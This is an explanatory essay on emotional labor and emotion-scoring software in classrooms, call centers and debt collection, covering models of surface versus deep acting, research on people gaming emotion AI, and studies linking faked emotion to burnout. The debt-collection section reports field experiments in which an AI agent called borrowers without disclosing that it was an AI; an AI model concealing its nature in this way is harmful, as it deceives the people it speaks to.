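Emotion scoring in classrooms usually monitors pupils, not workers. In 2018 news reports described cameras at Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China that scanned a classroom about every 30 seconds. The software sorted pupils' expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised, and recorded whether they were reading, writing or slumped over their desks. One pupil told reporters that the cameras had made it feel too risky to let the mind wander. The cameras affected behavior, but a pupil who is afraid of being caught daydreaming may only have learned to look attentive.

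In Hong Kong, Find Solution AI sold 4 Little Trees, a program that watched pupils' faces through their own cameras while they did exercises and tests. CNN reported in 2021 that 83 schools were using it, up from 34 a year earlier. The company's founder, Viola Lam, said that pupils who used it did 10% better in exams. To show that emotion recognition helped, the company would need to compare these pupils with similar ones who did the same exercises with the camera off.

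In 2022, the news site Protocol reported that Intel had developed software meant to detect whether pupils were bored, distracted or confused. Intel was still testing the idea with Classroom Technologies, an American company whose teaching software runs on top of Zoom. These reports are too old to show what any of the three systems does now. The European Union has since banned most emotion AI in schools and workplaces.

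In a classroom, teachers perform the emotional labor, since their employers expect them to be patient and enthusiastic. Software that scores teachers' voices or faces for enthusiasm is much less well documented than software that monitors pupils. But a school could use pupil monitoring to score a teacher indirectly, by averaging her pupils' moods over a lesson, just as a call center can score an agent by a customer's sentiment.

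Such a score could easily penalize good teaching. The software might classify students scowling over a hard algebra problem as angry, while it would classify students listening to the teacher's jokes as happy. A teacher who knew that the school's head was monitoring the average score would have a reason to tell more jokes.

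## How workers adapt to scoring, and what it does for service

A teacher who tells more jokes can easily raise her pupils' mood score and satisfy the software. Call-center agents whose pay depends on sounding warm also have several ways to raise their scores, some more draining than others. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this choice. It does not describe any real call center.

### A model of two kinds of acting

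Suppose the insulted agent can add warmth to her voice through an amount s of surface acting and an amount a of deep acting. The software can't tell them apart, so her display is s + a, and her employer pays her w for each unit of it. Each extra unit of acting takes more effort than the last. Measured in money, surface acting costs her cs²/2 and deep acting costs her ka²/2, which leaves her with:

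w(s + a) − cs²/2 − ka²/2

She adds surface acting until the burden of one more unit equals what it earns her. At that point cs = w, so s = w/c. By the same reasoning, a = w/k.

Let c = 2 and k = 4, which makes deep acting the harder of the two.

| Pay per unit (w) | Surface acting (s) | Deep acting (a) | Total display | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

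Doubling the rate doubles the warmth that callers hear and quadruples the burden of her effort, but she still comes out ahead because her bonus rises from 3 to 12. If the employer instead sets a target of 3 units and deducts w for each unit she falls short, each unit up to the target is still worth w to her, so she displays the same amounts as before. At the lower rate she loses 4.5 (a deduction of 3 plus effort equivalent to a loss of 1.5). At the higher rate she avoids any deduction, but her effort is equivalent to a loss of 6, so she is worse off while the employer gets twice the warmth.

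Two-thirds of her display is surface acting at either rate, so in this model paying more does not increase the share of deep acting. An employer who wanted a larger share would have to make deep acting easier, as Delta tried to do in its classes. If training cut k from 4 to 2, she would do twice as much deep acting and the same amount of surface acting, because every extra unit still pays.

Suppose instead that she gets a fixed bonus if her display reaches a pass mark of 3 and nothing if it doesn't. The easiest way to reach it is again 2 units of surface acting and 1 of deep acting, which takes 6 units of effort. If the bonus is larger than 6, she displays exactly 3, since going further earns her nothing. If it is smaller, she gives up. A colleague who finds both kinds of acting twice as hard needs a bonus of more than 12. With a bonus of 10, she reaches the mark and he doesn't try, whereas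 under pay per unit he would have displayed half as much warmth as she did. Someone who is naturally cheerful might collect the bonus without acting.

Training also works differently under a pass mark, where deep acting replaces some of her surface acting instead of adding to it. If k falls to 2, she can reach 3 with 1.5 units of each kind of acting, at a cost of 4.5.

The model leaves out a lot. In the model, the agent's thirtieth call of the day takes no more effort than her first, years of acting do no lasting damage to her health, and deep acting works whenever she tries it. Deep acting is also assumed to be harder than surface acting, though an agent who sympathizes easily might find the opposite. The only way she can raise her score in the model is by sounding warmer. In practice, she may find ways to raise it that callers don't notice or don't like.

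### Why rewards muddy a score

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study people who misrepresent their emotions because software is judging them. In its main case, a company uses emotion AI to decide how much compensation to offer customers, and it wants to give the most to those who are most upset. Customers know this, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Economists call this a signaling game because each customer's display signals how upset they are, which the company can't observe directly.

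Yu (2023), in *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, sets out an earlier version of the model. The company moves first and commits to a rule: for every extra unit of anger the software detects, the customer gets β more compensation. Each customer has a natural intensity, η, which is how upset she would sound if she had nothing to gain. She also has a gaming ability, γ, which is high if exaggerating comes easily to her. The anger she expresses is:

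x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how much she cares about the compensation. As in the two-strategy model, she exaggerates until exaggerating a little more would hurt her as much as it helps her.

The same formula can describe agents who exaggerate their warmth. Suppose the insulted agent naturally sounds fairly warm (η = 6) but is a poor actor (γ = 1), while her colleague naturally sounds cooler (η = 4) but acts well (γ = 5). Let m = 1 for both.

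| Reward for each unit of warmth (β) | Insulted agent's score | Colleague's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |

When nothing depends on the score, it ranks workers by how warm they naturally are. A moderate reward for scoring well gives them all the same score, and a larger reward reverses the ranking. Economists call the result "muddled information" because the score now mixes natural warmth with acting ability. Yu connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

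This matters if the employer wants to know who will be kind to callers when no software is scoring the conversation, because rewarding high scores has made them useless for predicting that. If the employer cares only about what callers hear, the colleague who scores 9 is still giving them more warmth.

The company in Yu's model can limit customers' exaggeration by responding less to the score. This is usually its best policy, but if the most upset customers tend to be bad at exaggerating, the company may do better by overreacting to small differences in anger. Customers then have to escalate to keep up with each other, which Yu calls a "rat race." Whenever the company uses the score, it relies on it more than would be best for the company and its customers combined, because the burden of exaggerating falls on the customers.

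On a private call, where nobody else hears the anger, the company always gains from using the score at least a little. In public reviews, encouraging anger can drive away other customers, and the company may lose more than it gains from the score. If the anger is public and customers care enough about the compensation, the company should ignore the score altogether.

Customers who exaggerate their anger also make work harder for the agents who answer the phone. If a company gives quicker appointments to callers who sound furious, agents will hear more fury, some of it faked. They then have to stay warm through more difficult calls, and any grade that includes customer sentiment will fall. Yu does see a possible benefit for staff. *How Can (A)I Help You?*, an account of the research from Yu's business school, Texas McCombs, suggests letting emotion AI handle irate customers first and bringing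 in people when a case needs more judgment.

### When a worse score earns the employer more

In the model, a software error that is the same for everyone does no harm. If the software rates every customer 10 points too angry, the company can subtract 10. Random errors do harm because the company can't predict them, and the more it relies on the score, the more compensation it misdirects.

But random errors also discourage exaggeration. A company does best to rely less on a noisy score, so customers gain less by acting furious. In Yu's 2023 version, extra noise always hurts the company, but it can help customers by more than it hurts the company.

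The result is stronger for employees than for customers. Yu and colleagues find that an employer using emotion AI to monitor staff may profit more when the AI is noisy, and that AI monitoring may be more profitable than human monitoring, especially with some noise. As with customers, one possible reason is that the employer ties less pay to an unreliable score, and agents put less effort into gaming it.

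The pass-mark example suggests another, less benign reason. Suppose the bonus is 20 and the mark is 3. If the software is perfectly accurate, the agent displays exactly 3. If it instead reads her display as 1 unit too high or 1 unit too low, with equal probability, a display of 3 fails half the time. To be sure of the bonus she has to display 4, which raises her effort, measured in the same units as the bonus, from 6 to about 10.7. With a bonus of 20, that is still her best choice. The employer gets a third more warmth for the same bonus, and she gets no extra pay for the effort that the software's errors add.

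If the bonus were only 10, she would do better to display 2 and hope for a favorable error. So in this example, noise raises the display only when the stakes are high. The example is much simpler than Yu and colleagues' model, and that model's result may arise differently.

These results do not justify buying bad software. In Yu's model, errors are unrelated to who is speaking, but real errors can depend on a worker's accent or naturally flat voice. Subtracting the average error from everyone's score would not help an agent whose own error is larger than average. The results are also theoretical, so an employer would need data from its own staff to know whether they apply.

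### Gaming the score in practice

There is little good evidence that call-center agents game emotion scores. The best evidence that people adjust to what they think software rewards comes from the hiring experiments, in which applicants described themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI assessor. It is easier to show that agents' scores can differ from the quality of their service, which makes gaming possible.

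Under Genesys' empathy formula, for example, an agent who has used two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones can raise her score from −20 to +25 by saying "I understand how frustrating that is" three more times. This takes a few seconds and does not get the caller a technician. If the score is instead based on the customer's sentiment, with extra weight on the end of the call, she has a reason to finish with a pleasantry that prompts a thank-you.

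A call-center manager writing in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) describes calls that AI sentiment scoring rated flawless but that turned out to need coaching. On one, the agent calmly and politely threatened to hang up, telling the customer, "If you place me on hold, I'll have to disconnect." Nothing suggests that this agent was trying to fool the software, but an agent who wanted to get rid of a caller without losing points could do the same on purpose.

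Workers can also learn the wrong lesson from scores. Tech Brew (2021) reported that agents using Cogito, the software behind MetLife's coffee-cup prompts, complained of too many "empathy" alerts. At least once, the software flagged an agent and a customer who were laughing together as interrupting each other. An agent who sincerely tried to comply with that alert would laugh less with customers, which would make the service worse.

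Workers may also manage their displays for reasons unrelated to pay. Roemmich (2023) points out that emotional labor can protect privacy, since a worker who shows the required cheerfulness keeps her real feelings to herself. Emotion AI threatens that protection because its purpose is to infer those feelings. One participant in the research called it a "privacy violation tool," and another said that being subject to it "drains the snot out of me." The insulted agent might therefore try harder to hide her anger when software is scoring her, even if the score doesn't affect her pay, because she doesn't want her employer to know how angry she is.

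### What better feedback does for service

The most careful recent study of AI and call-center coaching, *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025), examined a tool that did not score emotion. The study followed 147 agents at a large European financial company, who handled 187,839 calls in 2023. Most agents had a one-on-one session with a trainer about every two weeks. Before the company introduced the tool, the trainer prepared by choosing three of the agent's calls. Trainers and agents both said these calls were often unrepresentative, and the choice sometimes caused arguments.

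The tool analyzed transcripts of every call. It labeled the topic and the effective or ineffective communication techniques the agent used, and it measured how long she spoke, stayed silent or put the customer on hold. The company had defined all the labels in advance. Trainers saw the results on a dashboard and decided what to share with agents, who never had direct access to the data.

Two teams started using the tool in May 2023 and two more in July, while a fifth didn't get it until after the study. The company distributed calls at random, so no team got easier customers. Fouarge and colleagues compared how call times changed in teams with and without the tool, adjusting for the greater experience of agents in the fifth team. Their preferred estimate is that the new training shortened the average call by about 60 seconds, or 9% (rounded to 10% in the paper's summary). Each agent took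 roughly 200 calls a month, so this saved them about three hours a month.

Agents in their first few months gained the most. Their calls became 131 seconds shorter (17%), compared with 41 seconds (7%) for everyone else. New agents kept customers on hold for less time, probably because trainers could now see which topics they struggled with. More experienced agents used fewer fillers such as "um" and fewer hedges such as "maybe" and "I think," which accounts for much of the drop in their talking time.

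Customer satisfaction rose by about 0.4 points, or 5%. The evidence is weak because the effect was significant only at the 10% level and customers rated only about 7% of calls. Still, there was no sign that agents were saving time by being curt.

The estimates may also be less certain than they look. There were only five teams, each with its own trainer, and the statistical tests allowed for similarities among each agent's own results but not among agents who shared a trainer. If one trainer happened to improve that summer, the whole team's progress would look like an effect of the software.

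Even if the gains are entirely real, they don't show that scoring warmth improves service. An agent who has learned the pension rules can answer a question without putting the caller on hold, whatever her tone. Some of the labels could discourage honesty, because "I think" is the right thing to say when an agent isn't sure. The study does support using data from all calls to decide what to teach, and having a person do the teaching.

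Who delivers the feedback may matter a lot. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment in which telling employees that their feedback came from AI had a negative effect, which was weaker among those who had been with the company longer. The paper suggests that companies might use AI to give feedback to veterans and human managers to give it to novices. In the study by Fouarge and colleagues, novices benefited most from AI analysis, but they heard about it from a trainer they already knew.

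### What vendors promise

Vendors' figures for emotion software are much larger. Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28-percent increase in customer satisfaction by coaching agents and supervisors* describes how Humana, an American health insurer, used Cogito's software. The software detected signs such as a steady rise in the pitch of the customer's voice, or the customer and agent talking over each other, and sent the agent alerts such as "speaking quickly." According to the case study, customer satisfaction rose by 28% and employee engagement by 63%.

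Both figures come from Cogito. The case study's results section lists them as results Cogito's clients experience "up to," which would make them the best among its clients and not necessarily Humana's. The study describes no comparison group and doesn't explain how satisfaction or engagement were measured. Satisfaction might have risen without the software if Humana was also hiring staff or fixing its billing at the time.

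The figures could still be accurate. But the satisfaction gain is more than five times the one Fouarge and colleagues found, and even with a comparison group, they could not be sure theirs was real. An employer considering such a product could ask the vendor to introduce it in a few randomly chosen teams first and compare their customers' ratings with those of the other teams. No such trial has been published after years of sales, which is a reason for doubt. In 2026 Tech Brew still concluded that workplace emotion surveillance was expanding without strong evidence that it improves work.

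### Whether customers want more warmth or more sincerity

A score for warmth can rise without customers liking the service any better, because they also judge whether the warmth is sincere. Fortune (2016) reproduced a cable company's response to a customer whose service had failed. The agent thanks her for five years of business, says "how sincerely sorry" he is, and explains that he too loves watching television with his family and gets frustrated when his cable fails, all before confirming why she called. Software that counts empathetic phrases would probably give him an excellent score, but the article remarks that a customer could be forgiven for thinking she hadn't reached a human being.

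In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Thorsten Hennig-Thurau and colleagues tested whether customers respond to how much employees smile or how sincere they seem. In a simulated service encounter, 223 consumers dealt with actors playing employees. The actors varied how much they smiled and whether they used surface or deep acting. Customers' moods depended on how authentic the display was, and the amount of smiling made no difference. If that holds in call centers, employers who reward more smiles or more sympathetic phrases may not improve customers' moods.

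The experiment was small, and its customers could see the employee's face. An agent on the phone has fewer ways to reveal that she is faking. Customers may also care less about sincerity when they want something simple. For example, a customer whose technician has missed three appointments would probably prefer a prompt visit from a surly technician to another sincere apology.

An employer who wants sincere service could ask customers whether the agent seemed to mean what she said, much as United did with its passengers. Customers would sometimes be wrong about what she felt, but their answers would measure perceived authenticity, which a count of sympathetic phrases does not. The employer would have to avoid tying much pay to the answers, or agents would have a reason to ask customers for good ratings.

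### Debt collectors, human and artificial

Fang, Chang and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, ran two randomized field experiments with a debt collection company. The experiments offer an unusual test of how much an employer gains when its display rules are followed exactly. Borrowers dealt with either human collectors or an AI agent that did not disclose that it was an AI. The researchers gave instructions about which emotion to display, and the AI agent followed them more accurately than people did, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

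The AI agent collected 49% to 94% more than the human collectors when the instructions suited the borrower, which meant positive emotion toward people who were slightly late and negative emotion toward those who were repeatedly late. Its advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative. This makes sense if human collectors, like the ones Hochschild interviewed, find it hard to suppress sympathy for a debtor.

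When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI agent did worse than people because it followed them anyway. Human collectors displayed the required emotion less accurately, and in this case their lapses seem to have helped the company. A collector told to sound stern may soften her voice when she hears that a borrower is only a few days late and forgot to pay. Software that scored her for sternness would mark this as a failure. An employer that strictly enforces its display rules therefore needs to get those rules right, because it is removing the discretion that lets workers correct them.

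The rules are hard to get right, partly because "negative emotion" covers very different emotions. *EmoDebt* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Liao and colleagues of the sound and wording of debt-collection calls. Strategies that evoked happiness or fear in borrowers shortened the time to repayment, while those that provoked anger hindered it. Faster repayment does not make it acceptable to frighten people, and a collector who tries to frighten a borrower could easily anger him instead. A score for the collector's own tone would not show which emotion the borrower felt.

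Other experiments, reported in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that AI callers were substantially less effective overall than human callers at collecting overdue consumer loans. Handing the calls over to people six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. The two sets of experiments used different systems, so differences in what the AI callers said or how they sounded could explain the conflicting results. Voice systems have also improved since, so neither result reliably shows what an AI collector could do now.

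Choi and colleagues also tracked borrowers long after the calls ended. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. An employer that judged its collectors, human or AI, by how each call sounded would not have noticed these differences.

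## What surface acting does to workers' health

An employer that judges calls only by how they sound won't notice how they affect the agent. Workers who do more surface acting consistently report more exhaustion, but how much of that exhaustion the acting causes is less clear.

### How strong the link is

In *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) combined 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. They looked at surface acting, deep acting, and "emotion-rule dissonance," the gap between what a worker feels and what the display rule requires. An insulted agent experiences this gap as soon as she gets angry, even if she shouts back instead of acting.

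| What Hülsheger and Schewe correlated | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Surface acting or emotion-rule dissonance, with poor well-being | 0.39 to 0.48 | 15% to 23% |
| Surface acting or emotion-rule dissonance, with job attitudes such as satisfaction | −0.24 to −0.40 | 6% to 16% |
| Surface acting or emotion-rule dissonance, with performance | −0.05 to −0.20 | Under 1% to 4% |
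| Deep acting, with emotional performance and customer satisfaction | 0.18 and 0.37 | 3% and 14% |

Deep acting had only weak relationships with well-being and job attitudes.

The last column is the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.45, surface acting explains about 20% of the differences in exhaustion between workers. The other 80% reflects everything else, including workload, health, life at home and errors in the questionnaires. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 65% of the workers who surface act more than the median are also more exhausted than the median, compared with 35% of those who surface act less. The difference between the groups is substantial, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular agent will burn out. "Explains" is only a statistical term here, and the figure would be the same if exhaustion caused the acting.

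The newest general meta-analysis, Nicole Humphrey's *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (2023), is larger, combining 545 correlations from 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction. She concluded that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees, depending on whether they use surface or deep acting. The strength of the relationships varied with culture, so an average across countries may not fit any one country. *The relationships between teachers' emotional labor and their burnout and satisfaction* covers 33,248 teachers, who have more autonomy than most service workers and know the people they serve. The correlations were still generally in the expected directions.

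A recent meta-analysis cited in *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper about sex workers, linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link for deep acting. The size of the correlation varies a lot between studies. Among 1,552 employees in *Emotion regulation resource profiles among employees* (2026), surface acting had a correlation of 0.28 with depression and 0.25 with insomnia. Among the nurses in *The relationship among emotion regulation, emotional labor, and job burnout* (2026), its correlation with burnout was 0.71, which would explain half of the variation. A higher correlation makes sense for burnout, which is more closely tied to the job than depression is, but 0.71 is high enough to suggest that the questionnaires for surface acting and burnout overlapped, as Grandey and Gabriel warned they can.

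### Why faking might be exhausting

The simplest explanation is that surface acting takes effort. An insulted agent has to listen to her own voice, hold back her irritation and explain the appointment system, all at once. *Emotional labor and burnout among nurses in Iran* cites evidence that suppressing emotion raises physiological arousal and reduces motivation.

Many researchers have relied on ego depletion, the theory that all self-control draws on one limited supply of energy. On this view, a worker who spends the morning holding back anger has less self-control left for the afternoon. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment* reviewed 12 studies that questioned workers repeatedly during their daily lives. Eight used ego depletion or related theories.

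Ego depletion has not replicated well. In the standard experiment, people do one task that requires self-control and then supposedly do worse on a second. The psychologist Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated such an experiment in 2016 at 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tried again in 2021 at 36 laboratories and found a very small effect at most.

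These experiments undermine ego depletion as an explanation for why workers report being more tired after days with more surface acting. *Too drained to help* (2015), for example, used ego depletion to explain why employees might help their colleagues less on days when they surface act more, but ordinary tiredness or a bad mood could have the same result without any general supply of self-control running out. The experiments don't cast doubt on the workers' reports themselves. They also don't show that surface acting is effortless, because they involved a few minutes of self-control, not an eight-hour shift.

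A second explanation is that the gap between feeling and expression is itself stressful. In Science News' *Why enforced 'service with a smile' should be banned*, Grandey described it as an "internal tension" that people want to resolve but often can't. *Driving it Home*, a study of 78 bus drivers, offers some support. On days when the drivers did more surface acting, they had more emotional exhaustion, insomnia and work-family conflict. Anxiety accounted for part of the link with exhaustion and insomnia, as expected if tension is the problem. But the anxiety could also have come from dealing with aggressive passengers, rather than from hiding a reaction to them.

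Hülsheger and Schewe also found that surface acting accounts for only part of the relationship between emotion-rule dissonance and poor well-being. The rest may come from feeling emotions that don't fit the job. If the agent's employer let her sound angry, she would no longer have to pretend, but she would still spend much of her workday angry.

Faking may also damage a worker's opinion of herself. The paper on Iranian nurses describes this as a separate route to strain, in which faked expressions lower people's self-worth and their belief in their own abilities. Hochschild's flight attendants, who worried about being phonies, would probably recognize the loss of self-worth. Felt authenticity is hard to study separately from faking, though, because someone who reports that she often fakes has more or less said that her expressions don't match her feelings.

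The evidence on self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to cope, supports this explanation less well. Among the 1,552 employees, surface acting had a correlation of −0.01 with self-efficacy. People can evidently fake emotions a lot without feeling incompetent, and some may take pride in doing it well.

The last explanation, from emlyon business school's *How to Escape a Surface Acting Spiral*, is that customers can tell when an employee is faking and respond with more hostility, which gives the employee more anger to hide. This probably happens, but if it were common and severe, surface acting should have a stronger negative correlation with performance than the observed −0.05 to −0.20.

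These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Agents need rest if the main problem is effort, but if it is dissonance, they need either permission to show more of what they feel or fewer reasons to be angry.

### When exhaustion leads to more acting

Sayre, Chi and Grandey (2025) suggest in *Surface Acting Loss Spirals* that some workers surface act because they are too tired to deep act, even if deep acting is easier on them and works better on customers. Deep acting takes energy at the start, because an agent who has been insulted has to think her way into sympathy for the caller. A worker who is short of energy may save it by faking sympathy, which leaves her more tired the next day.

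In two studies of full-time service workers, with 55 and 87 participants, Sayre and colleagues tested whether low energy and surface acting reinforce each other. Each morning for two work weeks, participants reported how much energy they had, and after work they reported how they had managed their emotions. Workers who started the day drained tended to rely more on surface acting, which left them with less energy. The first study supported the full cycle, but the second supported it only in part.

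The cycle could just slow workers' recovery, although "spiral" suggests that they get worse every day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent wakes up one point more exhausted than usual. Half a point would last until the next morning anyway, and the extra surface acting adds another 0.2. If the same proportions hold each day, she starts the second day 0.7 points above her usual level, the third 0.49 and the fourth 0.34. Without the extra acting, she would be down to about 0.13 by the fourth day. Her exhaustion would grow from day to day only if the two effects added up to more than one point for each point of exhaustion. The distinction matters because a cycle of slow recovery ends by itself if nothing else goes wrong, though in a call center another bad day may come first.

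Sayre and colleagues also asked what people did after work. Low-effort activities, such as relaxing with a book or a television series, slowed the cycle in both studies. Exercise and social activities did not, perhaps because drained workers have little energy to organize them. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to relax, so people who did may have recovered faster for other reasons, such as having no small children or second job.

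Workplace Insight's *Faking positivity at work is causing leaders to burn out* (2026) presents the research as a study of leaders, but the participants were service workers. The cycle may work differently for managers, who can often take ten minutes alone.

Other diary studies find evidence for the first half of the cycle. In *Is it Better to Give or Receive?*, 102 customer service representatives kept a diary for five days, and more surface acting during a day predicted more emotional exhaustion at the end of that day.

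### Stress after individual calls

In *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked call center agents to rate how stressful each call had been, from 1 to 5, when it ended. A daily diary can't show which calls harmed workers. Eighteen of the 24 agents at a South Korean city government's call center took part for a month in 2023. They also wore Fitbits, tablets on their desks picked up the vibrations of their typing, and other sensors measured temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide.

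Lee and colleagues dropped three agents from the analysis. One doubted the consistency of her own ratings, and the other two had given the same low rating at least 97% of the time, which may have been careless or accurate. After further checks, 7,442 calls from 15 agents remained.

About a third of these calls counted as high-stress, meaning that the agent rated them above her own average. An agent who averaged 1.15 had to rate a call only 2 for it to count, while one who averaged 3.2 had to rate it 4. This is a sensible way to compare an agent's worse calls with her better ones, but it doesn't mean that a third of the calls were very stressful.

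The researchers then trained models to pick out the high-stress calls. The best model ranked a random high-stress call above a random low-stress one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful information came from the call center's logs, including how long the call lasted, how much the agent wrote about it, and whether she marked it as a complaint.

Vedant Das Swain, one of the researchers, overstates the study's findings by saying in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* that the logs reveal more about how someone feels "than a wearable ever could." Removing the logs from the model that used all the data lowered its score by less than four percentage points. In addition, the agents' Fitbits recorded heart rate variability, an important sign of stress, only during sleep.

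In interviews with 13 of the agents, eight said that stress rose when a customer's problem stayed unresolved or unclear. This was the most common complaint about calls, ahead of rudeness. Three mentioned having to repeat themselves, and three mentioned callers who wanted empathy as well as an answer. One agent listened to a caller vent for about 11 minutes, until the caller said that talking had helped. "I pretended to be happy," the agent said, but "feelings hidden behind that smile really hurt."

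Eight agents said that one call could affect the next, and four of them said they didn't have enough time between calls to release tension. Seven agents sometimes had to leave the office, some because the stress was overwhelming. One gets up before writing down what the last call was about. An employer that shortens the gap between calls may therefore be cutting the time agents use to recover, though this inference rests on interviews rather than measurements.

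The agents also rated their surface and deep acting after every call. Lee and colleagues used those ratings only to screen out careless answers, so the study doesn't show whether calls with more surface acting were more stressful. The interviews suggest that a difficult call can be stressful for reasons largely unrelated to acting. For example, the man with three missed appointments would be hard to deal with even if the agent could say whatever she liked.

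### Whether surface acting causes the exhaustion

Most of the evidence comes from workers' own reports of both their acting and their health. A nurse who fills in a questionnaire after a terrible week may exaggerate both, and her mood would then create a correlation between them even if acting had no effect on health. This probably inflates many of the figures, including the 0.71. *Too drained to help* is more convincing in this respect because coworkers rated how much each employee helped, and an employee's own mood can't directly change a coworker's rating.

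Exhaustion may also cause surface acting. Sayre and colleagues found that tired workers do more of it, and their results support an effect in each direction. If both effects exist, the correlation in a one-time survey combines them and makes surface acting look more harmful than it is.

Personality could also explain the correlation between surface acting and exhaustion, even if neither causes the other. Xu, Cao and Huo, in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Emotional Labour in Hospitality and Tourism*, cite studies of hospitality workers in Turkey, Pakistan and the United States in which more neurotic people did more surface acting. Neurotic people worry more and are easily distressed, so they would probably report more exhaustion in any job.

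The survey of 1,552 employees allows a rough check on a related trait. It measured how much trouble people have managing their emotions in general, which had a correlation of 0.28 with surface acting and 0.57 with depression. The correlation between surface acting and depression was also 0.28. If a stands for surface acting, d for depression and t for trouble managing emotions, the standard formula for the correlation between a and d among people with the same t is:

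(r_ad − r_at × r_dt) / √((1 − r_at²)(1 − r_dt²))

With these figures, the correlation falls from 0.28 to about 0.15, and the variation that surface acting explains falls from 8% to 2%, so a single trait can account for much of the link. But this may correct too much. If years of faking make people worse at managing their emotions, the formula removes part of the harm along with the confounding.

Diary studies largely rule out personality as an explanation for the link between surface acting and poor health, because they compare a worker's bad days with her own better ones. But a bus driver who slept badly after a day of surface acting probably had different passengers the day before, and difficult passengers could explain both the acting and the bad sleep.

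Abusive customers are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for why workers feel worse on days with more surface acting. A caller who insults an agent gives her anger to hide and also ruins her afternoon, so those days would be worse even if hiding the anger did no harm. Other features of the job could have a similar effect. *Synthesizing What We Know and Looking Ahead* (2011), a meta-analysis, found more surface acting in jobs with high demands, frequent customer contact, little autonomy and little support, all of which can wear people out by themselves. QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor*, a guide for child-welfare agencies, points out that such reviews identify what is associated with emotional labor, not what causes it.

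A study could separate the effects of surface acting from those of abuse by comparing equally abusive calls. If agents felt worse after the calls on which they faked their emotions more, the acting would be a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues collected the kind of data this would require, with ratings of acting and stress for each call and a log of complaints.

The longitudinal studies are also short. Sayre and colleagues followed people for two weeks, and the customer service representatives kept their diaries for five days. Studies of this length can show that a day of faking precedes a tired evening or morning, but not whether faking leads to burnout, which develops over months or years. A worker who is tired on Tuesday may have recovered by the weekend. The review of 12 momentary studies also found that their quality varied greatly.

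The findings may not apply to every kind of display rule either. Lennard, Scott and Johnson (2019) point out that the case against surface acting comes from jobs that emphasize positive emotion, such as customer service. A debt collector who fakes sternness toward someone he feels sorry for is also surface acting, but hiding sympathy may affect him differently from hiding anger.

I think surface acting probably causes some exhaustion. Workers describe it as tiring, the link appears from day to day within the same person, and it seems to persist when someone other than the worker rates the outcome. But the 15% to 23% in the meta-analysis is better read as an upper limit on the damage, because some of it is due to difficult customers, tired workers and overlapping questionnaires.

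### The proposal to abolish display rules

Some researchers think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. In *Emotional labor threatens decent work* (2015), Grandey, Deborah Rupp and William Brice argued that organizations and customers should abandon formal expectations about which emotions workers display, and that employers should instead treat workers in ways that make them feel good about the job.

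Their first argument is that requiring positive emotion creates dissonance and uses up energy workers need for the task itself, such as making the coffee, while the employer gets little in return. Grandey told Science News that nobody had shown that stores with bigger and more frequent smiles make more money. Customers may say they liked a friendly employee and plan to come back, but that doesn't mean they spend more. When a store is busy, they may prefer a fast cashier to a cheerful one.

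The other arguments are about fairness and would hold even if the health effects were small. Formal display rules restrict workers' autonomy and can undermine their sense of competence and belonging. Grandey, Rupp and Brice add that employers undervalue emotional labor, that customers treat the people who do it with disrespect, and that company policies lead workers to undermine themselves. The insulted agent's case illustrates all three. Her employer pays her to answer calls but not for the warmth it expects, the customer can call her an idiot, and the rules require her to apologize to him.

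The proposal is narrower than "abolish" suggests. Grandey told Science News that she objected to extreme cheer that workers have to keep up all day with all sorts of people, not to an initial smile. She and her colleagues also accept that emotional labor may be a core part of some jobs, such as looking after children or sick people. Caring workers may feel less dissonance because they see caring as part of who they are. If employers do require emotional labor, Grandey wants them to train and pay workers for it and give them time to recover.

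In the same journal issue, *The bright side of emotional labor* (Humphrey, Ashforth and Diefendorff, 2015) makes the opposite case. It argues that the harm comes from surface acting, not from emotional labor as such. Deep acting doesn't harm well-being and goes along with better performance and more satisfied customers. Many workers don't need to act, because they already feel what the job requires. For workers who identify with the role, being warm to customers can affirm their sense of who they are. On this view, employers should choose people who suit the job, give them more autonomy and ask them to express positive emotions.

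This reply is persuasive about workers who like their customers, but it is less helpful to the insulted agent, who might be perfectly suited to the job and still be furious. Training her in deep acting would help only if she has the energy for it, and research on loss spirals suggests that the most exhausted workers don't. Hochschild would add that if the agent talks herself out of justified anger, it harms her in a way that these questionnaires may not detect.

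A 2011 meta-analysis of working conditions linked rules about hiding negative emotions to surface acting, and display rules in general to deep acting. An employer might therefore ask for warmth and stop forbidding irritation. But the two rules are hard to separate in practice, because an agent can't sound warm to a customer who is insulting her without hiding her anger.

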